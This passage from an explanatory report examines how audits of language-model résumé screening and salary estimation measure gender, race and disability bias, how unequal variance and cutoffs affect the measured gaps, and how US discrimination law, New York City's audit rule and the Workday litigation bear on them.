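They also examined candidates with no work experience. The résumés showed general skills only in the descriptions of past jobs, so these candidates' skills were hidden too. For them, the models' preference for women shrank by 0.040 in log odds, and the penalty for disability grew by 0.050. The preference for Black candidates remained positive, and its decrease of 0.019 was not significant.

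Wang, Shen and Thaler interpret these changes as behaviour like statistical discrimination. The test shows whether missing information changes the average treatment of a group, but not whether models treat the hidden skills as more variable in one group. Heckman and Siegelman's argument concerns the second question.

#### Does further training amplify bias?

The paper compares ten pairs of models, each with a version from before and after further training, which the paper calls alignment. After alignment, the effect of being Black rose by 413% and the penalty for disability by 152%, but the weight on qualifications also rose, by 235% to 352%. Before alignment, the models chose almost at random and responded weakly to everything on the résumé.

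This is a version of the problem Allison found in comparing coefficients across groups. Dividing each demographic effect by the effect of a month's work experience puts both versions on the same scale:

| Candidate's trait | Log odds before | Log odds after | Months of experience before | Months of experience after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.026 | +0.126 | +3.3 | +3.8 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
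| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −4.4 | −2.6 |

Relative to experience, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only modestly. The disability penalty shrank relative to experience and to each of the other four qualifications. Measured in log odds, the further training did increase the effect of demographic traits on actual choices, which matters to applicants. But most of that increase came with a stronger response to the whole résumé, so it is weak evidence that training made these traits more important relative to qualifications.

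### Salary estimates and the limits of averages

Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a recommendation for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. They ran four models at a temperature of 0.5 and one at zero, and collected one answer per request. The average estimated salary was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and assigned role (ordinary recruiter or senior expert), by 0.98% to 2.82%.

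Like a wage offer, a salary estimate involves no cutoff, so the usual variance objection does not apply. A difference in spread can still change the average in dollars. Suppose a model's estimates under two names have the same median and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the standard deviation is 25% under the first name and 20% under the second, the average will be about 1.1% higher under the first, because an estimate above the median by a given factor adds more dollars than one below it by the same factor removes.

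That is similar in size to some of the gaps Keita and colleagues found. Extreme values mattered in one case, Llama in the senior role, where excluding résumés with any estimate above $250,000 reduced the gap from $2,715 to $963. Unequal spread is still unlikely to explain the overall result, because the gap remained significant in all ten combinations after the researchers trimmed extreme differences, and male versions received the highest estimate for a résumé more often than female ones.

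The wording of the résumés is a bigger concern. Male versions might describe the applicant as a "senior manager" and female versions as a "people manager". To separate the effect of wording from that of gender markers, Keita and colleagues combined each kind of wording with male and female names, honorifics and pronouns on 300 résumés. The table gives the effects on salary for the ordinary recruiter.

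| Model | Male name, honorific and pronouns | Male-coded wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the wording accounts for the whole male advantage. In the senior role, the male name, honorific and pronouns had a significant effect only for Llama.

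The job suggestions show why an audit needs a noise floor to distinguish steering by gender from random variation. GPT-4o-mini's top five titles often differed between the male and female versions of a résumé. But in a small test with eight other résumés, changing the applicant's gender changed the titles no more than repeating the same prompt did. Keita and colleagues measured overlap as the number of titles on both lists divided by the number on either, and found 0.53 between male and female versions and 0.52 between two answers to the same prompt.

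### One model, two directions

Different answer formats can give opposite results for the same model. Llama-3.1-8B favoured women by 0.84 percentage points when Gao and colleagues asked it for yes/no decisions, and it also favoured women when Wang, Shen and Thaler asked it to choose between two candidates. But when Keita and colleagues asked it to estimate salaries, it gave higher estimates for men, even when the descriptive wording was the same.

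These results need not conflict. In the salary audit, the model had to "predict the candidate's annual salary", and a model could predict higher pay for men while favoring women for interviews. The audits also used different applications and different signals of gender. A gap in one outcome is therefore poor evidence about a gap in the other.

The table compares the four audits on the questions that determine how far the variance critique applies.

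| Audit | Answer format | Qualifications | Yes rate | Randomness | Could unequal spread or the cutoff explain the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no | Varied, but no results by strength | 13% to 91% | Temperature zero, no reruns | The cutoff affects the size of the gaps. Unequal spread could explain some of them, but not Qwen3.5's. |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Yes or no, rating, ranking | 12 profiles in each field | 56% in hiring | Temperature zero, no measured noise floor | A lack of borderline profiles could explain the yes/no null result. The ratings and rankings have no cutoff. |
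| Wang, Shen and Thaler | Choice between two | Varied and measured | 50% by design | Default settings, one answer per pair | Neither explains the preferences between groups. A stronger response to everything explains much of the reported amplification. |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary, job list, recommendation | Varied between résumés, with some wording that differed by gender | None | Mostly temperature 0.5, small rerun test | There is no cutoff. Unequal spread can affect dollar averages but probably does not explain the overall gap. |

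## Which kinds of gap count as discrimination

A name-swap test can show that a name changed a decision, but that doesn't settle whether the change was discrimination. An employer who rejects someone because of a name might be penalising the applicant's group, assuming that its members have weaker unobserved traits on average, or assuming that those traits vary more or less than in other groups. Neumark's level effect combines the first two. He gave two reasons for separating the level effect from the effect of differences in variation, and both are weaker for a language model than for a field experiment.

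### Three routes to the same refusal

Suppose an employer wants workers with productivity above 60 and interviews anyone who seems to have at least a 20% chance of that. The employer estimates productivity at 50 from one application and 70 from another. For White applicants, the employer expects true productivity to vary around that estimate with a standard deviation of 12.

| Applicant | Chance of exceeding 60, weaker application | Chance of exceeding 60, stronger application |
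|---|---|---|
| White | 20.2% | 79.8% |
| Black, with a two-point penalty | 15.9% | 74.8% |
| Black, with an assumed average two points lower | 15.9% | 74.8% |
| Black, with an assumed standard deviation of 10 | 15.9% | 84.1% |

With the weaker application, the White applicant narrowly gets an interview and the Black applicant does not, whichever of the three reasons applies. The penalty and the lower average have the same effect on both applications, so researchers cannot use callbacks to tell them apart. The narrower spread hurts the Black applicant with the weaker application, but with the stronger application it makes the Black applicant look like a safer choice than a White applicant with the same résumé.

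A language model could behave in any of these ways, depending on what it has learned to associate with the name.

### Neumark's case for setting spread aside

Neumark wrote in 2012 that, to his knowledge, the legal literature did not treat assumptions about variance, true or false, as discriminatory. Measuring only the level effect therefore isolates the conduct that is most clearly illegal.

Neumark found his other reason more compelling. An employer who penalises a group in an experiment will presumably penalise real applicants from that group too. But the effect of unequal spread depends heavily on the narrow range of qualifications the researcher gave the test applicants, so he regards it as an artefact of the study.

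He concedes that employers in this situation treat the groups differently, and that one might call this "second-moment" statistical discrimination. The term refers to variance, which is a second moment of a distribution, while the average is the first. The dispute is therefore about whether this treatment should be called discrimination and whether it would continue outside the experiment.

Neumark mentions a small economic literature on employers who dislike risk and penalise a group because its productivity seems less predictable. If such an employer lowers its rating of every application from that group by the same amount, Neumark's correction will count the penalty as part of the level effect, γ, even though it comes from a belief about variance.

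### A refusal because of the name

American lawyers call it disparate treatment when an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, forbids it.

Two Supreme Court decisions make it hard to argue that gaps based on assumptions about a group's spread don't count as discrimination. In 1978 the court ruled that Los Angeles could not make female employees pay more into their pensions because women live longer on average. The generalisation was true, but the law protects individuals, and many women do not outlive the average man. In 2020, in a case about gay and transgender employees, the court asked whether the employer would have decided differently if the employee's sex had been different. A name-swap test makes nearly the same comparison by changing the name and checking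 whether the model's decision changes.

Neither case involved an assumption about variance, but the reasoning easily extends to one. The Black applicant with the weaker application would have got an interview under a White name, whether the employer assumed a lower average or a narrower spread. Neumark cites a rule against filling gaps in an application with assumptions about race or sex, and that rule seems to cover assumptions about spread as well as averages. The lack of legal writing on variance in 2012 is therefore weak evidence that the law permits such assumptions.

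Intent is a bigger obstacle for a claim about a model. An employer may not know that its screening software reacts to names, so a court might not consider the resulting refusals intentional. A name-swap test can show that the name caused the refusal, but not what the employer knew.

### When unequal outcomes are enough

A claim of disparate impact does not require intent. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Jordan Mills, 2026) describes it as a claim that a selection procedure disproportionately excludes a protected group. The employer can defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related and that the business needs it. A penalty, a lower assumed average and a difference in spread can all produce unequal selection rates, so a plaintiff does not need to distinguish them at the outset.

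The federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give it low priority. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) was interpreting the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII unconstitutionally. According to CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026), the office objected to holding employers liable for unequal effects without regard to their likely intent, and would instead use disparities to uncover intentional discrimination.

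The opinion also covers the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. The proposal then went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

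Employers still face private lawsuits. The Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains, and Title VII has not changed. If courts adopted the department's view, however, the variance critique could become a useful defence. An employer could argue that a gap came from unequal spread and was therefore poor evidence of intent to exclude anyone.

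Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Mills reports that since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the use of AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect. Since October, employers in Connecticut have been unable to cite their use of an automated tool as a defense against a discrimination claim. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias, but testing does not guarantee protection.

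### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year. The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of them, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

The city's rules define the ratio in two ways. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool only gives scores, the auditor does the same with the share of each group that scores above the median score for all candidates.

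These definitions give different results when one group's scores are more spread out than the other's. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same average but standard deviations of 1.5 and 1. A tool that selects everyone more than two units above the average selects 9.1% of the first group and 2.3% of the second, an impact ratio of 0.25. If the tool only reports scores, the ratio compares the share of each group above the median, which is half for both, giving a ratio of 1. An employer could then interview only people above the original cutoff and produce the same unequal selection rates despite the audit ratio of 1.

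The median version does detect a constant penalty. If both groups' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and every score in one group is lowered by half a unit, the ratio falls to 0.77. For tools that give scores, the city's measure is close to what Neumark recommends, since it changes with a shift in level but not with a symmetrical difference in spread. This insensitivity to spread is a weakness if employers use the scores to pick a small shortlist.

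Neither ratio isolates the effect of a name, because the audit normally uses real candidates who also differ in qualifications. A name-swap test does isolate that effect, but it is limited by often using invented candidates.

Mills reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing misdirected complaints and superficial reviews of published audits. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 for each day of a repeated violation.

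### The Workday litigation

The leading American case about screening software has not reached these questions. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for sorting job applications, after employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He alleges disparate impact by race, age and disability, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). He claims that Workday acted as the employers' agent, not that it was his prospective employer.

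In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together. Mobley had to meet only a low standard at this stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The court accepted that he had adequately alleged a single policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. It did not decide whether the system discriminates.

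On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the plaintiffs' later additions to the case. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that these include claims under California law, including on behalf of applicants outside the state, and a claim that the software uses signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology considers only qualifications, not protected traits.

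A name-swap test could check part of that defence. If changing only the name changed the software's recommendation, Workday's description would be wrong. But software that ignored names could still reject people for employment gaps caused by illness, which a name-swap test would not detect.

The plaintiffs cannot rely on Workday's own tests because a judge ruled in 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects its bias-testing data, Law360 reported. On 10 November, Workday asked the court to split the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined, into individual suits. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills. The court has not yet ruled on whether a gap caused by unequal spread is discrimination.

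### From test résumés to real applicants

Neumark's worry about artefacts is a good reason not to apply a measured gap directly to real applicants. It is not a reason to ignore the effect of spread, because an auditor can measure the gap at each level of qualification and then weight the results to match the people who actually apply:

gap for real applicants = sum of (share of real applicants at each strength × gap at that strength)

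Two models can both favour White names by 9.4 percentage points when every test résumé is one unit below the cutoff. The first model imposes no penalty, but its reasoning makes scores vary more under White names (standard deviation 1.5) than under Black names (standard deviation 1). The second has a standard deviation of 1.5 under both names and subtracts half a unit from every Black applicant's score. The table applies the formula to three employers. Its first column gives the percentages of applicants who are two units below the cutoff, one below, at the cutoff, one above and two above.

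| Employer's applicants | Gap from unequal spread, in points | Gap from the penalty, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly weak (30%, 30%, 20%, 15%, 5%) | 3.1 in favour of White names | 8.8 in favour of White names |
| Balanced (10%, 20%, 40%, 20%, 10%) | None | 10.5 in favour of White names |
| Mostly strong (5%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 30%) | 3.1 in favour of Black names | 9.8 in favour of White names |

Neumark is right that the penalty carries over better between employers. Its effect stays between 8.8 and 10.5 points, while the effect of unequal spread shrinks, disappears or reverses. But at the employer with mostly weak applicants, unequal spread still causes a real loss for Black applicants of about three interviews per hundred applications.

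The formula gives the right answer for both models without Neumark's equal-weight assumption. An employer that audits its own model has the real applications on file, unlike a researcher who tests human employers. The simplest approach is to submit a random sample of those applications, each under several names, as Gaebler and colleagues did with applicants for teaching jobs. The sample then has the right mix of strengths without any weighting.

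An outside auditor with only invented résumés can weight each one by the share of real applicants at its strength divided by the share of test résumés at that strength. If the test has equal numbers at all five strengths, the weakest résumés need a weight of 1.5 and the strongest a weight of 0.25 to match the employer with mostly weak applicants. Uneven weights reduce precision, and here 1,000 weighted résumés give roughly the same precision as 820 unweighted ones.

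Weighting cannot make up for types of applicant that the test left out, and it works only if the auditor matches the features that affect the model's response. Matching on résumé strength may not be enough if the model also reacts to the length of a résumé or the type of job. The weights should also suit the question. To find out how many Black applicants lose an interview because of their names, the auditor should weight the test résumés to match those of the employer's Black applicants, whose qualifications may differ from those of applicants in general.

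Gao and colleagues measured gaps in how each model treats invented candidates for entry-level jobs, which they identified by words such as "assistant" and "coordinator" in the job titles. The same model could show a different gap with stronger applicants or for senior jobs.

Gao and colleagues used only distinctively Black or White names, but many Black applicants have names that are common in every group. A model that responds only to distinctive names would affect fewer real applicants than the test suggests.

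### What else a name signals

A separate objection is that a name like Lakisha may signal poverty as well as race, and a foreign name may signal that the applicant is an immigrant. This objection is about which trait the decision-maker responds to, while the variance critique is about how a response becomes a yes or no. A name that signalled only race could still produce a gap if the unobserved variance differed between groups, and a model that deducted points for assumed poverty would produce a gap even if the variances were equal and there were no cutoff.

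Suppose a model deducts one point for a name that signals a Black applicant and two for a name that signals a poor background. An auditor who compares wealthy-sounding White names with poor-sounding Black names will find a gap of three points and may attribute all of it to race. Neumark's correction would not separate the two deductions, because both are part of the level effect. The auditor would need to vary race and class separately across the names.

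How much this distinction matters legally depends on the claim. An employer accused of disparate treatment might argue that the model responded to class rather than race. That argument is less helpful against a claim of disparate impact, because lower scores for distinctively Black names fall mostly on Black applicants, whatever the model associates with those names.

An audit's conclusion can depend on which cue it uses to signal a group. Tonneau and colleagues compared different cues for the same group across 14.8 million prompts. Young and Matthews report that the cues changed the models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped, so the measured bias varied in both size and direction. An audit that uses names could therefore find that a model favors a group, while an audit that uses a different cue finds that the model disfavors it.

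Young and Matthews suggest one reason why names and explicit labels might produce different results. Developers train models to respond carefully to race and sex, so a label may prompt more caution than a name does. They predicted that a bias in pain treatment would appear with names but not with labels. In their test of four models, no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons with either cue. This does not refute the idea, because the results are still compatible with differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

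An auditor can test for unequal spread by varying the strength of the résumés and the cutoff, but this doesn't show whether the gap depends on the cue used to signal race. To test that, the auditor has to keep the résumés and cutoff fixed and replace the names with other names or explicit labels. If the direction of the gap changes, the auditor can still report how the model treats each cue, but not a single effect of race.
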